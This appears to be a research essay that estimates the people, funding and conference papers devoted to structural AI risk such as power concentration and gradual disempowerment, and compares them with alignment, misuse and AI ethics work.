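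Other people's lists of organisations also show how incomplete any single list is. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment suggests ACS, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as places to do relevant research. Hadshar's profile of power concentration instead lists Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, and two organisations with similar names, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. According to a LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, the work comes largely from Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, with some scattered efforts elsewhere. (The writer admits that naming EuroSafeAI is a plug.)

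Forethought is the only organisation on all three lists. The lists differ partly because power concentration and gradual disempowerment are different, though overlapping, subjects. They also have different purposes, since a job seeker needs to know who might hire, not only who already works on the problem. But it would be a mistake to assume that any one list covers everybody.

The obvious sources for counting individuals are the author lists of relevant papers, workshop programmes and academic profiles. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who used the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300. The tag covers academics regardless of employer, but researchers choose their own tags, and the tag doesn't show how much of their time they spend on the subject.

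Two incomplete lists can also help to estimate how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose that one list, compiled from staff pages, has 20 people who work on structural risk, and another, compiled from the authors of papers, has 30. Ten people are on both. The staff list therefore includes a third of the authors. If it also includes a third of everybody else, the whole field has about 60 people:

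estimated total = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60

The two lists together name 40 different people, so about 20 of the estimated 60 are on neither list. These numbers are only an illustration. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That's doubtful in a small field, because someone with a paid research job has more time to write papers. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low. 60 people would also be fewer than 60 FTEs if some of them worked on the subject part-time.

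### What 80,000 Hours estimates

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control, and says that for many other risks the number is "in the tens". It also estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power.

80,000 Hours bases its figure of 1,000 on McAleese's 1,100, according to a footnote, so the figure is not independent evidence. McAleese's total includes about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, such as campaigners at Pause AI and officials at the European AI Office, but 80,000 Hours describes the 1,000 as people "doing research into AI control and alignment". McAleese's 600 technical FTEs would fit that description more closely.

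The footnote for the "tens" cites a book of economic history by Angus Maddison, the source of a graph of world incomes elsewhere in the chapter. Presumably someone attached the wrong note, but as published, the chapter doesn't show how the figure was reached. 80,000 Hours gives no number for gradual disempowerment in that chapter, so citing "in the tens" as a count of people who work on it would go beyond the source.

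Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration* (published in April 2025 and updated that December), is slightly more specific. She knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who are working on the risk, and even fewer who do so full time. She doesn't name them or say how many work at each organisation she lists.

Hadshar is well placed to know because she works at Forethought, as 80,000 Hours mentions when introducing an interview with her. That also means she is counting her own colleagues and has an interest in attracting more people to the subject. In *New 80k problem profile* she calls the profile an interim overview and warns readers not to take it as a consensus view. Her warning is about the risk, but the headcount deserves at least as much caution.

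Hadshar's few dozen and the total of between 15 and 72 measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. Hadshar counts people, many of them part-time, and 36 people who each gave the subject half of their working week would make 18 FTEs. Her topic also includes sudden seizures of power by individuals, which the strict count leaves out, and excludes scenarios in which AI systems end up with the power and no human does. Both estimates suggest that dozens of people, rather than hundreds, do dedicated work on these overlapping problems.

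### Newer estimates from 2026

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an 80,000 Hours article from February, Qureshi (2026) thinks McAleese's figure of 1,100 is probably an undercount, for the same reason as the CHAI researcher. She estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, but gives no list or calculation.

The number of people working on structural risk and the total for the field should either both come from McAleese's list or both include people outside it. If the real total is 3,000, then 15 FTEs would be 0.5% of it and 72 would be 2.4%, but these percentages make structural risk look more neglected than the evidence allows. The extra people in Qureshi's estimate work at places that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. Some of them presumably study structural risk, but they are counted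 only in the total.

Comparing 80,000 Hours' estimates over time can also mislead. Its earlier profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, counted about 300 people. When a reader asked how there could still be so few, the author explained that the definition covered only direct work on AI safety, so even writing the profile didn't count. The increase from 300 to "a few thousand" therefore reflects a looser definition as well as real growth.

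In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, Olson (2026) wrote that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese counts 90 technical FTEs at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and another 20 in governance at DeepMind and OpenAI. A large airliner seats 300 people or more, so Olson's comparison allows for nearly three times McAleese's total of 110. Even an exact count of safety staff would be little help in estimating how many people work on structural risk, because a company's safety team might spend all its time on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and dangerous capabilities.

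### Headcounts for alignment, misuse and AI ethics

The same dataset gives a usable estimate for technical alignment. Removing evaluations, AI security, multi-agent alignment, interdisciplinary work, forecasting and lock-in research from the 604 FTEs leaves 455. That is a little too strict, since some evaluations test whether models pursue the wrong goals, but the remaining miscellaneous category includes work on jailbreaks, which belongs partly under misuse. A range of 450 to 600 FTEs seems reasonable for the organisations McAleese found. Including academics he missed would raise it.

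Removing multi-agent and interdisciplinary groups also prevents some double counting. McAleese's technical table includes ACS, PIBBSS, Conitzer's group, Softmax and Formation Research. If all 604 FTEs count as alignment, any comparison with the higher structural-risk figure counts the 23 people at those five groups twice.

The dataset covers only part of the work on misuse. The five AI security groups (Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research) have 21 FTEs between them. Some of the 100 people in evaluations also test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but the table doesn't show how many. A proper headcount would add biosecurity specialists, cyberdefence teams and the staff who look for abuse at AI companies, and whoever did the count would have to decide how much of their work concerns AI.

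AI ethics work is even harder to count from a list built around the safety of future AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme Centre together have 55 FTEs in the table. McAleese assigned these FTEs to AI safety, so they may leave out much of the institutions' ethics work. They also exclude the university departments and "responsible AI" programmes where many ethicists work. The Leverhulme Centre's 25 FTEs are already included in the higher structural-risk count.

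These counts are too incomplete to compare with the 15 FTEs for structural risk. Comparing 15 with 21 would suggest that almost as many people work on structural risk as on misuse, but most of the people who defend against cyberattacks and weapons were outside the scope of McAleese's list.

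## Adding up the money

Grants are better documented than working hours because many foundations publish what they gave and to whom. One can add up what the main funders give to AI safety, then look for the part that goes to structural risk. The second step is harder because funders rarely list structural risk as a grant's purpose.

### The total for AI safety

Manifund, a platform where donors make grants in public, lists 13 funders of AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In the November 2026 edition, their giving adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

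| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
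| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. By one estimate, it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, so older overviews of the field are useful only as historical records.

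The 2025 column mostly records grants, while the 2026 column relies heavily on plans. Coefficient Giving is allocating its $1 billion to all catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. The GTR fund's $10 million is a guess based on a promise of €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

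Funders can also announce far more than they have paid out. Manifund cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes but paid out just under $200 million. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate for AI safety alone, and by November the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

Some money appears in more than one row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so both rows include that money. For 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its last $2.8 million on applicants through Lightcone Commons, which also counts it. Manifund is right that such overlaps barely affect the total, since $1.75 million is 0.3% of $566 million. But structural-risk funding is so small that one overlap of that size could badly distort a count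 of it. It's safest to count money only when it reaches the people who do the work.

Other money is missing altogether. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out a $160 million grant to the AI safety organisation Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The database shows $324 million for its main AI fund in 2025, but Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. The $566 million figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the field's scale, but its last two digits are unreliable.

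### How to find one topic in a grant list

Searching a database by topic might be a quick but imperfect way to find structural-risk grants. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, and by November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) states in its notes that AI assigned most of the topic labels and that some may be wrong. The database also includes lump-sum guesses for funders that don't report their grants, and these can't be sorted by topic.

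A more reliable method is to go through the grants one by one and calculate a minimum and a maximum. One analyst did this for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The analyst looked at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years.

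The minimum for each cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on it. The maximum also counted the full grants to organisations for which it was one of two causes. AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the $34.2 million. The analyst used the average, $29.4 million, as a best guess.

The same method works for structural risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the amount for every organisation. The minimum is the total for ACS and Forethought, the two organisations on the list from the three groups that came closest to the strict headcount. The maximum adds PIBBSS, which appeared in the headcount as a possible contributor, and four organisations that work on institutions, democracy or collective decisions.

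| Organisation | Recommended | Part that depends on matching donations | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $706,000 | $306,000 | Minimum and maximum |
| Forethought | $103,000 | none | Minimum and maximum |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | Maximum only |
| Effective Institutions Project | $378,000 | $358,000 | Maximum only |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | none | Maximum only |
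| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | none | Maximum only |
| Plurality Institute | $100,000 | none | Maximum only |
| **Total** | **$2,645,000** | **$1,658,000** | |

The minimum is $809,000, or 2.4% of the round, and the maximum is $2.6 million, or 7.7%. The maximum depends on a debatable choice of organisations. Adding the Centre for the Governance of AI, which might spend some of its $756,000 on questions about power, would raise it to $3.4 million.

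Averaging the minimum and maximum made sense for AI as a whole, where the maximum was only 9% above the minimum. For structural risk, the maximum is more than three times the minimum, so the midpoint of $1.7 million would mostly reflect how many doubtful organisations the list included.

Nearly all of these grants are for general support, which an organisation can spend on anything it does. Even the minimum is too high if ACS or Forethought spent some of the money on other work, and counting only grants reserved for structural risk would give a total of zero. Applying the rough assumption from the headcount, which counts the first two groups in full and the other five at a quarter, gives about $1.3 million, or 3.7% of the round. This is still a guess, but it uses the same assumption as the headcount.

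The fund's own categories don't help much. Applicants could ask for consideration under "fairness" or "freedom", and applications that targeted at least one of them received $15.4 million, or 45% of the round. Treating both categories as structural risk would give an estimate almost six times the maximum above. The general track was also meant to support fairness and freedom, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026).

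The total depended heavily on who judged the applications. The three judges on the Freedom Track were responsible for 83% of the money in the table. They recommended $689,000 for ACS, while the six judges on the Main Track recommended $17,000. A different panel could have produced a much smaller figure from the same applicants that year, so one round isn't enough to show a trend.

### When a pledge becomes money

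Matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere, make up 63% of the money in the table, compared with 28% in the round as a whole. Without them, the minimum falls from $809,000 to $503,000, and the maximum from $2.6 million to just under $1 million.

The lower the matching rate, the harder a pledge is to claim in full. ACS gets $1.50 for every dollar it raises, so it needs about $204,000 from other donors to claim its full $306,000. The Effective Institutions Project gets only 25 cents per dollar and would need to raise more than $1.4 million to claim $358,000. Both deadlines fell after the announcement, so it can't show how much either group received. Another grantee, ALTER (2025), reported late that year that it was still looking for donations to unlock its match.

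The fund's figures are also easy to double-count. Under ACS's $706,000, the fund lists an early grant of $30,000 and the $306,000 pledge, both of which are already included in the $706,000. Adding all three would credit ACS with over $1 million.

### Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Coefficient Giving affects the structural-risk total most. Its two relevant funds list 232 grants for 2025, worth $409 million. Moving 1% of that money into or out of the structural category changes the estimate by about $4 million, which is more than the maximum estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

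One possible structural grant is the $3.6 million that Open Philanthropy lists for research on "AI Trends and Impacts" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. Research on impacts could cover anything from wages to the speed of progress, and the grant's listed focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", is no more specific, so the grant belongs in the maximum estimate but not the minimum. A proper estimate would require reading the descriptions of all 232 grants and asking about the largest ones.

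Manifund is much smaller but easier to search, because it publishes each grant and often the donor's reasons. It gives experts, known as regrantors, a budget to spend as they see fit. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle, including these grants:

- $365,000 for Forethought, from five regrantors
- $100,000 for a feature film about gradual disempowerment, from two regrantors
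- $40,000 for Transluce, for a project on democratic oversight of AI
- $25,000 for PIBBSS

Forethought and the film alone make up 23% of the cycle, which would suggest that structural risk is rather popular with regrantors. But Manifund's "2025" cycle ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and all of Forethought's money is dated February 2026. So is Transluce's a month later. For the calendar year 2025, only the film and PIBBSS remain, which gives a range of $100,000 to $125,000. (The film counts only if telling the public about a risk is a way of reducing it, which seems fair, though it adds nothing to the research.)

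A separate $1 million round in 2026 also included relevant grants. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists $50,000 for work on "token taxes", a proposed tax meant to reduce how much AI concentrates power. It also lists $33,000 for a project called "Empirical econ - applied AI transition for quantitative econometrician". This could be research on how the economy adapts to AI or an econometrician's move into AI, so I count it only in the maximum.

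An upper limit is enough for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.16 million in total. Even if all of them had gone to structural risk, which is very unlikely, they would add no more than that to the total. Manifund notes that the fund's public database is missing about $4.9 million from its whole history, but two separate records match for 2025. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, covers governance after human-level AI arrives, but none of its grants were public by November.

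### Calls aimed at power and the economy

The clearest example of funding for structural risk comes from a funder outside Manifund's table. In Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute offered up to $4 million for projects that reduce the concentration of power through AI, and it has since awarded grants to 13. They include:

- a model by Formation Research of how likely different kinds of lock-in are
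- a risk index of how AI concentrates power under different types of government
- a framework for weighing competition against national security when American agencies apply antitrust law to AI companies
- investigations by journalists into who controls AI and how its developers lobby

The Future of Life Institute expected to award between $1 million and $4 million in total and does not publish the amount for each project. It took applications in 2024 for projects of up to three years and planned to pay in annual instalments, so treating $4 million as one year's spending would be wrong.

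One of the 13 grants also pays the Center for AI Safety to write its own call for research on safeguards that are hard to remove from open models. This research relates to power because open models could give more people access to AI, provided that releasing them doesn't help those who want to misuse it. Someone adding up the money could reasonably count the research under misuse, and should avoid counting the money twice if the center passes it on.

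The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists five grants. The most relevant gives the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $40,000) to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international peace. Another, for a researcher at Uppsala University, deals with AI's ability to coerce people, which fits better under misuse. A third is for teaching an agent to adapt to new teammates, which has little to do with power. The foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it hadn't yet published.

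The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants need the same project-by-project reading, since their name doesn't settle the matter.

The OpenAI Foundation might eventually outspend all of these. According to Manifund, the foundation treats AI's economic impacts as part of its AI resilience agenda but is developing a separate programme for them. It hasn't said how much it will spend on that programme, so the only defensible figure for now is zero. AI companies also pay outside economists to study AI's effects on jobs and wages. Those grants could count towards structural risk if someone can identify the projects and amounts.

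The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, has six topics, including power concentration and AI's gradual effects on people's development and behaviour. An equal split among the six would give those two roughly €2.4 million to €5.6 million a year, but this is unlikely because the fund says it chooses people rather than fixed projects.

### Foundations that work on AI and the public interest

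Some relevant money comes from foundations that wouldn't describe their grants as AI safety. Humanity AI is a joint fund set up by ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* names recipients for $8 million. The other $10 million was for an open call that Humanity AI hadn't yet launched.

None of the named grants has structural AI risk as its stated main purpose, so the minimum is zero. The maximum could include $500,000 for the AI Now Institute's work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and $500,000 for TechEquity, which tries to hold the technology industry responsible for its economic effects. It could also include $3 million for AI Civics, a project on how communities can have a say in the way AI is built and used. That brings the maximum to $4 million, half of what Humanity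 AI has awarded.

The European AI & Society Fund supports similar work. It offers eight teams up to $70,000 each, or at most $560,000 in total, to study market power in AI (*Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows*). Their topics include the investors and suppliers that AI start-ups depend on and automated trading in Europe's energy market, which could easily bear on structural risk.

### The structural-risk total for 2025

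The table below adds up the grants that can be dated to 2025, or at least partly assigned to it. It leaves out everything from 2026 and the smaller cooperative AI grants, which wouldn't change the totals much.

| Funder | Minimum ($ million) | Maximum ($ million) | What the maximum includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 0.8 | 2.6 | Seven organisations |
| Coefficient Giving | 0 | 3.6 | The MIT grant |
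| Manifund regrantors | 0.1 | 0.1 | The film and PIBBSS |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0 | 1.2 | Every 2025 grant |
| Future of Life Institute | 1.0 | 4.0 | The whole call on power concentration |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **11.5** | |

This is between 0.3% and 2% of the total when the institute's call is added to the $566 million for AI safety. The lower figure is generous in one respect, since it includes general support and a pledge that ACS may never have claimed. The true share could be higher than the upper figure, which includes only one of Coefficient Giving's 232 grants. If another 3% of that foundation's money went to structural questions, the upper estimate would roughly double, to about $24 million.

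Accounting for multi-year grants could instead lower the 2025 total. If the Future of Life Institute spread $4 million evenly over three years, only $1.3 million would count toward 2025, and the maximum total would fall to just under $9 million. A few million dollars seems more plausible than tens of millions, but the records can't rule out the larger figure.

### Figures for alignment, misuse and AI ethics

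The best starting point for estimating alignment funding is the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. That figure is too broad, because security work often deals with misuse and fieldbuilding trains people for every part of the field. But one grant alone, the $160 million for Resolution, is 14 times the maximum for structural risk in 2025, though it dates from 2026. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes it as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever.

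Recipients' announcements are another source, but adding them to the funders' totals could count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that the safety research group received in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Those three funders each have a row in Manifund's table. Part of the $30 million was also conditional, since $719,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 was a matching pledge.

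The best comparisons with misuse come from single funding rounds, where the same judges had the same money to spend. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, biosecurity received $2.3 million to $2.9 million, about the same as the maximum for structural risk. Almost all of the $2.3 million went to two projects, SecureDNA and SecureBio. Biosecurity covers more than AI, so the amount for AI misuse may be lower. In the grantmaking.ai round, three projects on biological risks received or were offered a total of $138,000, compared with $50,000 to $83,000 for structural risk. Two of the three were about screening orders for synthetic DNA.

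The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies set up through an industry body, has distributed most of its $10 million or more since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several studies of cyberattacks and one of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. It also lists a University of Toronto project on how punishment regulates groups of AI agents, so even this fund isn't limited to misuse.

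For AI ethics, European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, less than €3 million a year. The €10 million in the title is a new pledge and isn't part of that figure. Humanity AI's $8 million is of a similar order. The two coalitions provide only a small part of AI ethics funding, which also includes university budgets, government research grants and their member foundations' separate giving. Their funding also overlaps with the structural count. If half of AI Now's $500,000 is counted under structural risk, only the other half should be counted under ethics.

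### What the AI companies spend themselves

All these totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety and governance staff. McAleese's dataset has 110 people doing this work at four large companies. A 2023 estimate put the cost of such a person at $400,000 to $600,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the four companies spend $44 million to $66 million a year on them. The true figure is probably higher, because pay has risen since 2023 and the estimate doesn't include computing power for large experiments.

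Most of the people he counted do technical work, so leaving out the companies makes alignment look less well funded than it is, and structural risk look less neglected by comparison. Adding $66 million to the total would reduce the maximum share for structural risk from 2% to 1.8%, and adding computing costs could reduce it much further. But a company might also have economists who study full-time how AI changes work and who gets the income, and their salaries would count as structural spending. A funder could get a better estimate by asking the companies what they spend on each kind of work, with salaries and computing listed separately.

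## Counting the publications

Publications are easier to count than grants or working hours, because conferences and journals put titles and abstracts online and a language model can sort tens of thousands of them. But a model can only sort papers into the categories it has been given, and the main counts of AI safety papers have no category for structural risk. They are therefore more useful for measuring research on alignment, misuse and ethics than research on structural risk.

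### Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 main-track papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 to find out whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. None of the safety abstracts named Black communities. Four machine-learning conferences supplied about three-quarters of the papers, three natural language processing conferences supplied about a fifth, and three conferences on ethics and society supplied the remaining 2.5%.

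They classified the papers in two stages. First, a language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into exactly one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe
- AI ethics, meaning research on harms to people and groups
- reliability and explanation, for narrow systems or ones already in use
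- everything else in machine learning

Silva and Oduro told the model to label a paper as safety or ethics when in doubt, since the second stage could remove papers included by mistake but couldn't recover dropped ones. The model kept 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a newer version of the model rated safety or ethics as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

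The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The growth rate was highest between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of those accepted throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

A LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, has similar results for three of the same conferences. It covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, of which 2,328 are about safety. Safety's share was 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, one of the three. This agreement makes the trend somewhat more credible, but both teams used DeepSeek models with similar categories, so they could have made the same mistakes.

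The post also supports the objection that lists of safety organisations miss many academics. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation, programme or funder on the team's list. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations, which is far too few to explain why it found none for the other 804 papers.

### How reliable the labels are

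Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of the papers to a second model, Gemma, from a different developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.89.

The weakest label was motivation, which records whether safety or ethics is a large enough part of a paper's motivation for the paper to count. Agreement was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva and Oduro point out that 77% of the papers pass this test, so chance alone would produce much of the agreement. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one label being very common, is 0.79. One of the two researchers also read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about motivation, and sided with the study's model on 29.

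This human check is reassuring about the choice of model, but it relied on one person reading titles and abstracts, and it can't reveal papers that both models got wrong. The weak kappa probably matters little for the growth of safety as a whole, because the number of papers before the motivation test grew in much the same way. It matters more for a small subject such as structural risk. The test removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates, and nobody knows how many of those dealt with structural risk in passing or as a secondary aim.

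The models also agreed fairly well on which broad group of topics a paper belonged to, with a kappa of 0.83. Silva and Oduro report no kappa for the individual topics within those groups. A topic with six papers could easily have had three or twelve if a different model had sorted the papers.

### No category for structural risk

Silva and Oduro divide safety papers into 19 topics. The three closest to structural risk are policy and governance (21 papers), multi-agent safety (19), and strategy and forecasting (6). Together they have 46 papers, or 2.1% of the safety total.

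The 2.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of structural risk's share of safety research, because the sample could contain fewer or more than 46 structural-risk papers. The multi-agent safety category includes work on collisions between robots, and the forecasting category would include a forecast of when models will pass some test, but neither topic concerns who holds power. The model might also have put a paper on how automation weakens workers' bargaining power under ethics, or under "everything else" if it classified the paper as economics.

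The definition of safety makes this worse. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition based on AI companies' safety frameworks, because those frameworks determine which risks make a company act. They note that it is narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes systemic risks. The narrow definition suits their argument about whose harms companies take seriously, but it excludes much of structural risk from the count.

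Some of the missing work could be among the ethics papers. The 20 ethics topics include misinformation and public discourse (187 papers), labour and data work (58), environmental and societal impact (33) and public-sector AI (25). These four topics contain 303 papers, or 7.2% of the ethics total. But a paper can fit one of them without covering how AI changes incentives or the balance of power. For example, a paper on a tool that detects fake news articles would fit under misinformation, and a survey of what companies pay data labellers would fit under labour.

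Adding the safety and ethics topics gives 349 papers. This is not an upper limit, because it leaves out any papers the model put under reliability or general machine learning.

The position-paper version of *Gradual Disempowerment* would be a good test of whether the safety topics cover this subject. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the ten conferences. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data once a venue accepts their study, and anyone could then check whether the paper is in the sample and which label it got. If the best-known paper on the subject is under "everything else", there is little point in searching the safety topics for the others.

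Other findings in the study depend less on the topics. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 11% mention any harm to people or social groups. Research on how AI changes a labour market or a ministry would usually need that kind of evidence, so these 2,182 papers can't include much such research, though they could include more theoretical work.

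*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* includes 45 papers on multi-agent safety, 26 on policy and governance and 8 on strategy and forecasting. Together, these 79 papers make up 3.4% of its safety papers. It has more than twice as many multi-agent papers as Silva and Oduro found, from fewer than half as many conferences, which shows how unstable the counts for small topics are. Part of the difference comes from the extra year, 2026, which accounts for 43% of the post's safety papers. The rest may come from how each team defined the topics.

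### Counts for alignment, misuse and ethics

The same topics give usable numbers for the three comparison areas. The table groups all of Silva and Oduro's papers by the area each topic fits best. This grouping is a judgement, and some topics could go in a different area.

| Area | Topics | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Alignment training, scalable oversight, agent foundations, monitoring, scheming and deception, model organisms, control | 585 |
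| Interpretability | Interpretability | 761 |
| Misuse | Red-teaming, adversarial robustness, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations, biorisk | 685 |
| Nearest to structural risk | Policy and governance, multi-agent safety, strategy and forecasting | 46 |
| Other safety | Harm and trustworthiness evaluations, auditing, AI welfare | 105 |
| AI ethics | All 20 ethics topics | 4,226 |

The alignment total is 585 papers without interpretability and 1,346 with it. Many people study what happens inside models to check whether they have the right goals. But Silva and Oduro also include work that gives general insight into how models reason, even if it uses toy models, so the higher figure includes papers that have little to do with alignment.

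The misuse figure of 685 papers is probably too high because it includes red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and some of those weaknesses would cause problems even without a malicious user. Dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, the topics that deal most directly with dangerous uses, have only 12 papers between them. The gap is so wide because a paper that breaks a model's safeguards rarely needs to specify what a criminal would do next.

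The main question in counting ethics papers is whether to include privacy. Silva and Oduro count research on how to train models without exposing personal data as ethics, and privacy makes up 949 of their 4,226 ethics papers. Without those, the ethics total would be 3,277, still more than all the safety topics combined.

The safety total also depends on the definition. Roytburg and Miller use a wider one that includes robustness and explainability, and only 27% of the papers they labelled as safety meet Silva and Oduro's definition.

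*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. These similar counts don't show that the fields are equally large, because the two sets were collected differently. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while the safety papers come from an earlier collection plus the output of 35 labs and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also didn't search machine-learning and language conferences for ethics papers, although about two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared there.

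### What conference papers leave out

Silva and Oduro found two papers on AI control in six years of conferences, while McAleese's dataset lists the equivalent of 11 people working on AI control full time. Control researchers evidently publish much of their work elsewhere, so a low number of conference papers is weak evidence that nobody is working on a subject.

Both conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes as a large part of safety work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints to their collection for the same reason, and because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

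A search limited to the main tracks of machine-learning conferences would probably miss even more of the work on structural risk than of the work on control. It would miss Paul Christiano's account of a slow-rolling catastrophe, which was a forum post, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which went to a workshop. It would also miss *When Autonomy Breaks*, a preprint by Krook (2025), who places himself "in line with the gradual disempowerment thesis". He argues that once AI outperforms people at making decisions, caring for others and even leading, people will stop practising those skills and lose them.

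A count of machine-learning conference papers would also miss most of economics, law and political science, where researchers publish in journals and sometimes spend years on a book. For example, MacInnes and co-authors published their argument about competition between states in *International Studies Quarterly*. A book might contain more on the subject than ten conference papers but would add only one to the total, so it makes sense to report books, papers and forum posts separately.

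Searching more sources helps only if the definition is also broad enough. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Georgetown centre CSET, covers journals and preprints as well as conferences. It estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety were released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page attribute 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to American organisations. That is 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall.

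But these tens of thousands of articles should contain almost nothing on structural risk. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* limits safety to effects that follow directly from what a deployed system does. It excludes, for example, an article about how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify, because it usually aims to change other people's incentives instead of showing directly how to make a system safe. Dividing a handful of structural-risk papers by 45,000 would therefore compare two subjects that ETO deliberately separated.

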